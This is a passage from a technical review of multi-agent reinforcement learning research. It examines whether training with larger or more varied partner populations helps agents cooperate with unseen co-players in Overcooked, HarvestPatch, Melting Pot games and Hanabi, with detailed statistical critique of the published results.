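| Population size (N) | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 0.48 |

The zeros in the first row are uninformative because a population of one has no pairs. But the increases from population size two to four and from four to eight were also statistically significant in every game.

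Something about training together seems to keep agents in small populations alike. McKee and colleagues suggest that agents differ because they start from different random settings and explore independently, but that alone wouldn't explain these increases. The average pair should then differ by the same amount in a population of two as in a population of eight, just as the average height difference between two people doesn't depend on how many people are in the sample. In Overcooked, any two agents spend half their episodes with each other in a pool of two but only an eighth in a pool of eight, so agents in the larger pool may be under less pressure to match each other's habits.

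To check the measure, McKee and colleagues trained groups of four HarvestPatch agents with an added preference for how rewards should be split between themselves and others. Groups whose agents all had the same preference scored 0.30, no higher than groups with no added preference. Groups with four different preferences scored 0.37, so the measure detects at least one difference that the experimenters introduced deliberately.

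This measure does not show whether the differences matter. Of two agents heading for the same apple, one may go up and then left, and the other left and then up. They count as completely different at the first step, though the outcome is the same. Eating and sparing the last apple of a patch also count as completely different, but that choice affects the rest of the episode. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) note that it is hard to capture meaningful diversity with a measure that ignores the details of the game. They instead counted which resources the agents had collected.

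For robots and other agents with continuous actions, *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) similarly averages over pairs and states but uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two actions are. Steering slightly left and steering slightly right then count as nearly the same. This removes some trivial differences, but the average still gives decisive moments no extra weight.

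### Performance with other populations

The next table gives the average test reward in the first three games and a skill rating in Capture the Flag.

| Population size (N) | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag (Elo) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1123 |
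| 16 | – | – | – | 1145 |

McKee and colleagues tested the first three columns with an analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the differences between population sizes with the differences between runs of the same size, and a value around 1 or below is no evidence of an effect. They found no effect in HarvestPatch (F(3,16) = 0.06) or Traffic Navigation (F(3,16) = 0.22), but a clear effect in Overcooked (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = 0.0077).

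Increasing the population from one agent to eight raised the Overcooked score by 103 points (52%), or about five soups per episode. Adding the second agent accounted for 64 of those points, even though the population of two was the least diverse and its members still spent half their time with their own copies. The difference between one agent and two was not significant by itself (p = 0.10), nor was the difference between two and eight (p = 0.49). The data support training with four or eight agents over self-play, but they cannot show that eight are better than two.

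Overcooked also had four times as many runs as the other games, so the two flat results may only reflect too few runs. With the same averages and spread but only five runs per size, Overcooked's F would have been about 1.3, well short of significance, so five runs could easily have missed an effect of that size in a game that variable. But HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation varied less from run to run. The published averages and spreads imply these 95% confidence intervals for the change in reward between one agent and eight: −27% to +19% in HarvestPatch, −11% to +18% in Traffic Navigation and +24% to +79% in Overcooked. The first two games may have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as in Overcooked.

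The analysis could also have been more sensitive. Much of the variation in HarvestPatch probably comes from the levels, since some have far more apples than others. The reported test treats all the runs as unrelated, but runs of different population sizes shared the same levels, so comparing them level by level would have removed this variation.

In Capture the Flag, the comparison uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns match results into a skill score. If one side's rating is d points higher, its expected score is

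1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Ignoring draws, a population of two should beat a single self-play agent about 74% of the time (d = 185). Four should beat two 65% of the time, eight should beat four 61% and sixteen should beat eight 53%. The last step is little better than a coin toss, even though it doubles the total training. Over the whole range, a population of 16 should beat a self-play agent 91% of the time. The ratings come without error bars, so it is hard to say whether the last step is a real improvement at all.

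A higher rating may reflect greater skill rather than better generalisation to unfamiliar opponents. If a larger population stops agents from cycling through weak strategies, they should beat familiar and unfamiliar opponents alike. In a cooperative game, one can separate skill from generalisation by comparing scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. This doesn't work for win rates, because a population playing against itself wins half its matches whatever its skill. The distinction matters for explaining the pattern across the four games, because the gains in Capture the Flag and Overcooked may have different causes, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants an agent that beats strangers.

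### More levels instead of more agents

In another experiment, McKee and colleagues kept self-play and varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000. They ran each condition ten times (nine in Capture the Flag) and tested the agents on their training levels and on 100 new ones. The table shows average rewards for the smallest and largest numbers of levels.

| Game | Training levels, 1 level | Training levels, 10,000 levels | New levels, 1 level | New levels, 10,000 levels |
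| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarvestPatch | 152.4 | 114.6 | 96.9 | 112.5 |
| Traffic Navigation | 65.5 | 59.0 | 6.3 | 58.9 |
| Overcooked | 359.7 | 284.4 | 0.4 | 274.0 |
| Capture the Flag | 213.6 | 161.7 | 3.0 | 150.5 |

Agents trained on a single level did very badly on new levels in every game except HarvestPatch, where wandering around and picking apples works on almost any level. With about 1,000 training levels, the gap in performance between training levels and new ones was small in all four games. Varying the levels therefore helped in every game, including the two where varying the co-players did not.

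Training on more levels helped agents on new levels but lowered their performance on the training levels. Part of the drop in the table may be due to which single levels the runs happened to use, especially in HarvestPatch, where rewards differed widely between levels. But a similar drop appeared in direct matches in Capture the Flag on one level that all the agents had trained on. Agents trained on 100 levels had an Elo rating of 1245 there and agents trained on 10,000 had 1124, so the first group should win about two in three matches against the second. On new levels, the agents trained on 10,000 levels were rated higher, at 1369 compared with 1248. Overcooked agents also did best on the training level after training on 100 or 1,000 levels, not 10,000.

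These results limit how far the findings on population size apply, because the experiment tested population size only on levels where the agents had trained. Agents trained in a population of eight in Overcooked coped better with new partners in a familiar kitchen, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would cope with a new kitchen, where self-play agents trained on one level earned almost no reward. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) introduced a benchmark that combines new kitchens with unknown partners.

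### Were the two games that benefited more interactive?

These results are only weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' proposal that larger populations help most in highly interactive games, because McKee and colleagues did not measure interaction. The four games do seem to fit the proposal. Two cooks in a small kitchen depend on each other for every soup, and a flag carrier needs to know what both opponents are doing, while apple pickers and travellers can mostly get on with their own tasks. But it is easy to sort four games to fit the proposal once the results are known.

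HarvestPatch is the hardest game to classify. If interaction means that co-players affect an agent's reward, the game is highly interactive, since one greedy player can destroy a patch for everyone. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how much the mix of players can affect returns. Populations of 30 agents with varied preferences about sharing reached a median return of 27.8, against 15.8 for populations of the same size with uniform preferences. The agents played within their own populations, so the study did not test them with unseen co-players.

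If interaction means that co-players change what the agent should do, HarvestPatch may be much less interactive. An agent that learns to pick greedily by training with copies of itself would probably learn the same thing from eight different co-players. The results fit the proposal only under this second meaning of interaction.

Even then, a flat result could mean that agents failed to learn to adapt when adapting would have helped. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents against pools of co-players with varied preferences. In games with several stable outcomes, the agents learned to adjust to their co-players. But in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on a single policy for all co-players and did poorly with new ones, some of whom rewarded cooperation and punished defection.

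In Traffic Navigation, the populations may have had too little variety to make a difference. Even with eight agents, expected action variation was only 0.18, about the same as with two agents in the other games. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a traffic game can produce incompatible conventions, but their game had more players and a collision penalty five times as large. Here, with a penalty of only 1 point and five randomly generated levels, some perhaps wide open, an agent's preferred side of the road may not have mattered much.

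Another possibility is that self-play agents had little to lose from unfamiliar co-players in the first place. The two experiments allow a rough comparison, although the numbers of runs and some of the levels differed. The HarvestPatch levels varied too much for a meaningful comparison. On a single training level, Overcooked agents earned 359.7 with their own copies in one experiment, while self-play agents in the other earned 199.5 with partners from the tested populations, a drop of 45%. In Traffic Navigation, the figures were 65.5 and 56.8, a drop of 13%. These drops suggest that the benefit in Overcooked was mostly better cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and that Traffic Navigation left much less room for improvement. Lanctot and colleagues' agents similarly lost almost nothing when they changed partners in an apple-gathering game.

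Several other differences between the games fit the results equally well. Overcooked has two players and Capture the Flag has four, while the other games have six and eight. An agent playing with seven copies of itself already sees a wide range of traffic, and one unusual player in a large group may have less effect than an unusual partner in two-player Overcooked. Agents in Overcooked and Capture the Flag also trained for at least three times as many steps, which gave self-play agents more time to develop habits that work only with copies of themselves.

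The games also differ in their rewards. Apples and goals bring frequent points for simple actions, while a soup or a flag capture requires a long sequence of correct moves. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that diverse teams are better at finding cooperative solutions when rewards are rare. A varied population might therefore help agents discover good strategies in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, in addition to preparing them for strangers. However, both games also gave small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting a tomato in the pot or picking up the flag, which weakens this explanation.

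The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the number of players, the length of training and the frequency of rewards all divide the four games into the same groups. A better test would vary only how strongly the players affect each other. Chen and colleagues came closer by measuring interaction directly on different maps of the same two-player games.

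## Measuring how strongly players affect each other, and whether it predicts the benefit

Chen and colleagues trained agents on 16 combinations of game and map, and measured how strongly the two players affected each other in each one. Within each game, agents usually gained more from a larger population where this influence was stronger, but each comparison is based on very few training runs.

### From influence on actions to influence on reward

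The measure grew out of a method for encouraging cooperation. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for influencing one another. If agent j sees what agent k does before choosing its own action, k's extra reward is

D_KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

where sⱼ is what j observes. The first term gives j's action probabilities after k's actual action, and the second averages those probabilities over all the actions k might have taken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is zero if j would have behaved the same way regardless. On average, the extra reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

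In a game called Cleanup, one agent trained this way moved only when it was going for an apple, so another agent could infer from its movements that an apple was out of view. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways.

Chen and colleagues kept the comparison but replaced the two actions with the co-player's whole policy and the agent's total reward. With π for the agent's policy, ρ for the co-player's and R for the agent's reward in one episode, the Level of Influence is

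I(R; ρ | π) = Σ_π P(π) · Σ_ρ P(ρ) · D_KL( P(R | π, ρ) ‖ P(R | π) )

P(R | π, ρ) is the distribution of rewards with one particular co-player, and P(R | π) is the distribution with a co-player picked at random. The formula averages the difference between the two over co-players and over the agent's own policies. The result is zero if the agent's reward does not depend on which co-player it faces. It is largest when the reward alone is enough to identify the co-player. With nine equally likely co-players, that maximum is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

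### Four games on four maps

The games come from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests, and belong to a family called "in the Matrix". Two players walk around a grid and collect two kinds of resource, each of which stands for one move in a simple payoff game. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive a payoff that depends on what they have collected, and then they start again. An episode lasts 2,000 steps, long enough for many encounters. Players see only the 5 × 5 cells around them and cannot see what the other player has collected.

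The table gives a player's payoff for each pair of moves, with its own move first.

| Game | 1 against 1 | 1 against 2 | 2 against 1 | 2 against 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Pure Coordination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Players can mix the two moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where move 1 is to cooperate, a player with three "cooperate" resources and one "defect" resource counts as 75% cooperative. Against a co-player with equal amounts of each, it earns 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.875.

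Each game had four maps: Small (6 × 6 cells), Medium (7 × 8), Large (9 × 13) and Obstacle (also 9 × 13). For every game and map, Chen and colleagues trained five separate self-play agents, one population of three agents and one of five. Every agent trained for 10 million steps. They then tested all the agents with the same four co-players, which were checkpoints saved after 1.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 5 million steps of a single self-play run.

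Populations of three and five both beat self-play in all 16 cases, but the margin varied widely between cases. On the Medium map of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average reward was 64.6 for self-play, 84.2 for the population of three and 83.5 for the population of five. On the Obstacle map of Chicken, the averages were 60.4, 65.2 and 60.6. The population of five scored below the population of three in four of the 16 cases.

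### Estimating influence from checkpoints

Nobody can list every policy a co-player might follow, so Chen and colleagues used checkpoints as a sample. They did six more self-play training runs for each game and map, one for the agent and five for co-players. They took four late checkpoints from the agent's run and nine checkpoints from each co-player run. The co-player checkpoints ranged from 0.2 million steps, when the co-player had learned very little, to 5 million. Each pair of agent and co-player checkpoints played six games according to the method description, but ten according to the results caption. For each agent checkpoint and co-player run, they compared the nine reward histograms, one for each co-player checkpoint, with their average. The final estimate is the mean of the resulting 20 values.

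Each of those values compares checkpoints from the same co-player run, so the estimate reflects how much the agent's reward depends on how far its co-player has trained, not on which convention that co-player's run settled on. Suppose that in Pure Coordination the co-players from one run collect red at every checkpoint and those from another collect blue. An agent that collects red would do well with the first group and badly with the second, but the calculation would give zero for each run and overall. This is a serious gap in a measure meant to predict how agents perform with unseen co-players. It matters less in this experiment because the four test co-players are also checkpoints of a single run.

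The next table lists the influence on each map, followed by the gain from a larger population. Chen and colleagues define the gain as the average of two changes in score, from one agent to three and from three to five. The score for three agents cancels out, so the gain is half the difference between the scores for five agents and for one agent (self-play).

| Map | Chicken | Pure Coordination | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
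| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1.29 / 1.4 | 1.12 / 1.8 | 1.38 / 7.1 | 1.40 / 5.2 |
| Medium | 1.36 / 3.8 | 1.07 / 1.0 | 1.39 / 9.5 | 1.43 / 8.1 |
| Large | 1.44 / 4.9 | 0.98 / 0.9 | 1.18 / 3.8 | 1.42 / 5.2 |
| Obstacle | 1.23 / 0.1 | 0.98 / 0.3 | 1.10 / 3.2 | 1.06 / 2.0 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

In every game, players influenced each other most on the map with the largest gain. That map was not the same in every game, so map size alone does not explain the pattern.

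### How much four maps can show

A correlation from four points has to be very strong to be statistically significant. For four points of normally distributed data, the two-sided p-value (the chance that unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction) is 1 − |r|. That gives about 0.01 for Chicken, 0.14 for Pure Coordination, 0.06 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.13 for Stag Hunt. Only Chicken is below the usual threshold of 0.05, partly because the population of five happened to do badly on the Obstacle map. If the gain is instead measured as the difference between self-play and the population of three, the correlations are 0.86, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.79, in the same order, and none is significant on its own.

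The four games are more convincing together than separately, and there is probably some real relationship between influence and the gain. If there were none, and the games were independent, the map with the most influence would also have the largest gain in all four games only once in 256 times. Expressing the gains as percentages of the self-play score still gives correlations between 0.83 and almost 1. Influence also predicts the gain better than the self-play score does in every game except Stag Hunt.

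But the games are not fully independent, because they share maps. In every game, the Obstacle map had the smallest gain and the lowest influence, though its influence tied with Large's in Pure Coordination. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract of the same work, leaves this map out and reports a similarly high average correlation of 0.85. Without the map, Stag Hunt's correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.67, and with only three points per game, even Chicken's correlation of 0.98 has a p-value of 0.14.

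The gains are also uncertain because each population size above one was trained only once per map. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that population size had a significant effect on all 16 maps, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ on the Medium map of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The published statistics imply 180 data points per map, but those points came from five self-play runs, one population of three and one population of five. Playing more episodes gives a more precise score for these agents, but it doesn't show whether another population of five would score the same. All the test co-players also came from one run, so an agent could do well just by happening to suit the habits they learned in that run.

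Total training also grew with population size, from 10 million steps for one self-play agent to 50 million for a population of five. As in McKee and colleagues' experiment, the results therefore don't show how well a single self-play agent would have performed if trained for as many steps as the whole population.

The influence values may also be too high because they were estimated from few games. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that small samples can give mutual information estimates well above zero even for unrelated quantities. With six games per pair, the error can be large. If rewards fell evenly into ten histogram bins whoever the co-player was, the true influence would be zero, but nine co-players with six games each would give an average estimate of about 1.1 bits. That is within the range of Chen and colleagues'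 values, 0.98 to 1.44.

A constant bias would not affect the correlations, but the bias may differ between maps because it depends on how spread out the rewards are. Tessera and colleagues guard against bias in their own measures by shuffling each agent's actions within an episode, repeating the calculation and counting a result only if it exceeds the average for the shuffled data. Chen and colleagues report no comparable check.

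### Spending a training budget according to influence

Chen and colleagues also tried using the measure to divide training steps among maps. Suppose a designer needs a policy for each of the four maps and has 120 million training steps in total. An even split gives each map 30 million steps, enough for a population of three. The influence-guided split gives 50 million steps, enough for a population of five, to each map whose influence is more than one standard deviation above the average. It gives 10 million, enough for one self-play agent, to each map more than one standard deviation below the average, and adjusts the other maps' shares to keep the total at 120 million. In all four games, this moved 20 million steps from the Obstacle map to the map with the strongest influence.

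Chen and colleagues report that the influence-guided split scored higher in every game. In tests from an earlier version of their paper, the advantage was significant in three games but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma (p = 0.22).

Their published scores for each map are less favourable. The next table shows the average improvement over self-play, calculated from those scores by weighting every map equally.

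| Split of the budget | Chicken | Pure Coordination | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 7.8% | 5.5% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Influence-guided | 7.0% | 7.4% | 16.1% | 12.1% |

On this calculation, the influence-guided split is clearly better only in Pure Coordination. In Chicken, going from three agents to five on the Large map added 4.5 percentage points, but going back to self-play on the Obstacle map lost 8 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra training went to a map where five agents did slightly worse than three.

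The difference may come from the weighting. If the published averages are taken over agents instead of maps, a map with five agents counts five times as much as a map with one, and the influence-guided split has the better average in all four games. A designer who needs one policy per map would care more about the average that weights maps equally. Chen and colleagues may also have trained new agents for this test.

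Measuring influence took six extra runs totaling 30 million steps, a quarter of the budget, and the even split did not receive these steps. Chen and colleagues found similar results with only two extra runs, or 10 million steps. So the method does not need a precise estimate of influence, perhaps because it mostly needs to identify the Obstacle map.

### What mutual information leaves out

Mutual information measures how well the reward identifies the co-player, not how much the co-player matters. Three invented games illustrate the difference. In each, the co-player is A or B with equal probability, the agent can follow policy X or policy Y, and rewards are deterministic.

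| | X with A | X with B | Y with A | Y with B | Influence | Value of adapting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game 1 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Game 2 | 50.1 | 50 | 49.1 | 49 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Game 3 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 1 bit | 5 |

In all three games, the agent's reward identifies its co-player exactly, so the influence is 1 bit. But the co-player shifts the reward by 10 in Game 1 and by 0.1 in Game 2. In Game 3, the co-player also changes which policy is best. An agent that knows its co-player earns 60, while the best single policy averages 55. The last column shows V, the potential benefit of adapting to partners, which is zero in Games 1 and 2 because X is always best there.

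Random variation in the rewards can even reverse the order of the two games. If rewards in Game 1 varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the influence there would fall to about 0.05 bits, far below that in Game 2.

The potential gain can also be large when influence is low. The corridor robot that always slows down earns 1 with every partner, so its Level of Influence is zero, but V is 1 if half the partners go left and half go right.

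These objections affect how to interpret the results. Moving from self-play to five agents improved performance most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by 20% on average, compared with 9% in Pure Coordination. But in any single encounter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player has collected, so an agent can't improve its payoff in that encounter by adapting its choice of resource to the co-player. Adapting could still help over many encounters if the co-player reacts to earlier ones. The population-trained agents may simply have become better at finding the other player and starting encounters. The benefit was smaller in Pure Coordination, even though the best resource to collect there depends entirely on the co-player.

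Comparing influence between the two games cannot settle this. Chen and colleagues warn that such comparisons are not meaningful because the games have different payoffs, and the same warning applies to McKee and colleagues' results. The Level of Influence may help predict which Overcooked kitchen benefits most from a larger population, but it cannot explain why Overcooked benefited and HarvestPatch did not.

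### Measures of effect size and of the need to adapt

Other measures use units of reward, which solves the problem of Game 2. *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner) defines an agent's impact as the largest effect it can have on the other agents' expected returns. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes the Value of Interaction, which compares an agent's expected return given another agent's actual action with its expected return averaged over the actions the other agent might have taken. Both measures would be a hundred times higher for Game 1 than for Game 2, but neither would distinguish Game 1 from Game 3.

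Policy sensitivity comes closer to the second meaning of interaction, in which a co-player changes what the agent should do. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, describe a co-player by a number κ, such as its aggressiveness, and ask how the agent's best policy moves when κ changes slightly. If a single number w describes the agent's policy and w* is its best value, the answer is

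dw*/dκ = −(∂²J/∂w∂κ) / (∂²J/∂w²)

where J is the expected return. Take J = −w² + 10κ. The co-player has a large effect on the return, but the numerator is zero because w = 0 is always best. With J = −(w − κ)², the formula gives 1, so the best policy moves exactly as much as the co-player does.

Shi and colleagues used this to adjust a trained policy when its opponent changed in a pursuit game. Before any further training, the adjusted policy earned more reward than the original. However, the method predicts only the effect of small changes, so it would not switch a robot from keeping left to keeping right. It also needs a model of how the co-player's behaviour affects the game.

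In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents learn about their partners only when the knowledge is useful. They trained agents in Overcooked with partners that were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving soup. In the main condition, the agent could decide which job its partner did. In another, it met the same range of partners but could not assign jobs. They then tried to predict each partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The predictions were most accurate in the main condition and significantly less accurate when the agent could not assign jobs.

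Training with varied partners was therefore not enough on its own to make agents learn much about those partners. Agents from the main condition also earned more reward with partners they had never met than agents trained with a single partner did. This supports the idea that varied partners help when their differences change what the agent should do, although partners who differ in speed are easier to adjust to than partners with incompatible conventions.

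Agents may not adapt even when adapting would help. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) measures adaptation as the average return in an agent's last 20 episodes with a partner minus the average in its first 20. The difference was small on average for every method tested.

How much the players interact also depends on how they have learned to play. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) count useful exchanges in Overcooked, such as one cook leaving an onion on a counter and the other putting it in the soup. In Counter Circuit, where one cook can do the whole job, agents from two training methods both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.2 useful exchanges and the other 1.8. A designer who measured interaction only with the second pair could conclude that this kitchen leaves little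 room for cooperation, when those agents had just not learned to cooperate.

V has a milder form of the same weakness, because estimates of it depend on which partners the designer samples and how well training finds a best response. V would still be a more suitable predictor to test. A rough estimate for each of Chen and colleagues' maps would take five training runs, one against each of the four test co-players and one against all four together.

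## Larger populations at controlled training cost: Overcooked, Hanabi and drawing games

A population of eight usually gets more training in total than a single agent, so its better results with unseen partners might come from the extra training rather than the extra partners. Three recent experiments control for this in different ways, and in all three, larger populations still did better with unseen partners, at least up to a point. In Overcooked, the gains levelled off at about four partners. In five-player Hanabi, scores fell somewhere between population sizes of eight and fifteen. In a drawing game, accuracy kept rising up to groups of 256.

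### Why no control is neutral

If each of N agents can both send and receive messages, and every sender trains with every receiver, including the one in the same agent, there are N² pairs. The table compares a group of eight agents with a single agent that talks to itself. Every column is measured relative to the single agent, whose training counts as 1.

| What the experimenter keeps the same | Total training | Training per agent | Training per pair |
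| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total training | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Training per agent | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Training per pair | 64 | 8 | 1 |

McKee et al. and Chen et al. kept training per agent the same, as in the second row. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) objects both to this and to keeping training per pair the same, as in the third row. When training per agent is fixed, each pair in a larger group practises less, so the group may do badly simply because its members have not finished learning to work together. Fixing training per pair means that each agent in a larger group trains for much longer and may overfit to its training partners. Keeping total training the same puts large groups at an even greater disadvantage.

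The problem is milder in best-response training, because only one agent learns. If that agent trains for a fixed number of steps with eight partners, it spends an average of one eighth of its practice with each. Producing the partners also takes compute, which an experimenter can include in the total or leave out.

If a larger population does better on a fixed training budget despite less practice with each partner, that is good evidence that partner variety helps. Flat or falling performance is harder to interpret, since the reduced practice could hide a real benefit.

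### Overcooked: partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues gave the learner a fixed training budget and used a method called PopGen to produce partners with little compute. A large language model reads a description of the game and proposes ways of playing it, such as specialising in putting onions in pots. It proposes about twice as many as needed and attaches a probability to each, which encourages less obvious suggestions. In a second query, the model merges the candidates into a shorter list.

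The model then writes a Python program for each behaviour. The program plays several episodes with a fixed partner, and a second model, which can read images, judges whether each episode matches the description. If too few match, another model diagnoses the problem and the first one rewrites the program, for up to five attempts. In Overcooked, rewriting raised the share of matching episodes from 41% to 63% on starting positions not used for feedback, so the programs still match their descriptions only roughly.

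Teiletche and colleagues varied population size by filling a pool of eight partners with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct programs, so a population of one meant eight copies of the same program. They generated five separate populations of each size and trained one learner with each. Learners in Overcooked trained for 4 million frames. Partners that a learner did badly with were sampled more often, with the hardest of eight appearing in 22% of episodes and the easiest in 3%. This should reduce the effect of limited practice with each partner, because the learner spends less time on partners it already handles well.

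The test partners were four scripts that no language model had written or seen. One only loads onions, another loads onions and starts the pot, and the other two only collect and serve soup. None of them does the whole job, so the learner has to do the rest.

With one or two distinct programs in the pool, every learner earned a reward of around zero with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more, the average reward with the worst partner was well above zero and peaked at 39. The average over all four partners rose by 34% from three programs to four, then levelled off.

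The result with the worst partner is the more convincing of the two, because all ten learners trained with one or two programs failed in the same way and the failure has a simple explanation. A learner that has only practised with cooks who load onions has never had to load any itself, so it is useless to a cook who only serves. Training with more programs makes it more likely that each job has been left to the learner by at least one partner. Learners trained with four programs could switch jobs. With the partner that loaded onions and started the pot, they loaded 0.2 onions per episode and served 8.1 soups. With one that only served, they loaded 5.2 onions and served none.

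The 34% rise is much less certain. In Teiletche and colleagues' main comparison, which used pools of four programs, the average reward was 121 with a standard deviation of 59 across five runs. If runs with three programs varied as much, a 34% rise would be about 31 points, with a standard error of 37. One test partner also accounted for about 70% of the average, since learners earned 341 with it and between 36 and 53 with each of the others. The reward with the worst partner averaged 31 with a standard deviation of 45, so some learners trained with four programs probably failed with one partner too.

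Teiletche and colleagues also report that diversity rose from 0 with one program to 0.51 with four and then levelled off. They measured diversity by converting each description into a vector and averaging the distances between the vectors. Unlike expected action variation, this measure compares the programs' descriptions rather than their behaviour, and more than a third of the test episodes did not match the description.

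Part of the rise may also come from how the average is calculated. If it covers all eight places in the pool, pairs of identical copies count as zero. Assuming all programs differ equally from one another, eight places split evenly between two programs would then score 57% of the maximum, with four programs 86%, and with eight 100%. The curve would therefore flatten even if the eighth program was as original as the second.

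This experiment controls for training time most cleanly of the three. The learner practiced the same amount at every population size, and writing a partner program took about 8 seconds on average across the test games, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner by reinforcement learning on a reward written by a language model. Adding partners therefore took very little time, though it did incur charges for using the language models.

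The findings apply to partners deliberately made different from one another. Adding self-play agents to the pool might have had much less effect. Teiletche and colleagues examined 20 self-play agents in this kitchen, and all of them spent at least two thirds of their recorded actions fetching and loading onions, so a larger pool of such agents would mostly add more agents that behave this way.

In their four-landmark game, pools of four self-play agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, which they describe as a similar collapse. Four agents that each picked a landmark at random would cover 2.7 on average, so the shortfall is about what the coverage calculation predicts for such a small pool. A larger pool of self-play agents should therefore help in this game, if the learner can work out which landmark its partner prefers.

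### Hanabi: many agents in one network

In Hanabi, memory often limits population size, because each agent usually has its own neural network and its own store of past games to learn from. When Hui and colleagues ran two earlier population methods on the five-player game, a server with 128 GB of memory and 48 GB of graphics memory could fit only one such agent.

Scalable Population Training (ScaPT) puts the whole population in one network. The agents share the large part of the network, which processes observations and stores information about earlier moves. Each agent has its own small two-layer module for selecting actions, so an additional agent adds only a module. A separate main agent learns to play with all of them and is then tested with unseen co-players.

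Agents that share most of a network could easily end up identical, so ScaPT also rewards the modules for acting differently. The quantity it aims to raise is the conditional mutual information

I(A; U | H) = E[ log( p(a | u, h) / p(a | h) ) ]

where h is what the agent has seen so far, u is the module and a is its action. The top of the fraction is the probability that this module takes the action, and the bottom is the average probability over all modules. The result is zero if every module acts alike and largest if the action alone identifies the module.

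Hui and colleagues cannot optimise this directly, because a module simply picks the action with the highest estimated value, and small changes to the network usually leave that choice as it was. They instead add a penalty to the training loss:

α · Σ Q(uᵢ, h, a), summed over every module except the one that acted

where Q is the value that a module assigns to the action and α sets the strength of the penalty. When one module hints "red", training lowers the value that all the others give to hinting "red" in the same situation.

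In two-player tests, the penalty was essential. With α = 0, the modules soon chose the same action almost every time, so the main agent was effectively training with one partner. It scored well in training but did worse with unseen partners. With α = 1, the modules stayed different. Raising α to 10 made them play worse without making them more varied. The penalty's drawback is that it discourages agreement even on moves that are good under any convention.

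To compare population sizes, Hui and colleagues ran the two earlier methods in the same shared network. One method encourages agents to produce different sequences of play, and the other rewards a mix of actions across the population. The table shows scores in five-player Hanabi, where the maximum is 25. The first number in each cell is the score with agents from other runs of the same method, and the second is the score with 40 self-play agents from four methods not designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

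| Population size | Trajectory diversity | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.08 / 3.71 | 8.13 / 7.08 | 7.88 / 6.18 |
| 5 | 9.91 / 8.38 | 9.51 / 8.84 | 11.07 / 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.04 / 9.86 | 10.98 / 10.48 | 10.61 / 11.39 |
| 15 | 8.98 / 9.01 | 6.78 / 8.25 | 8.40 / 9.10 |

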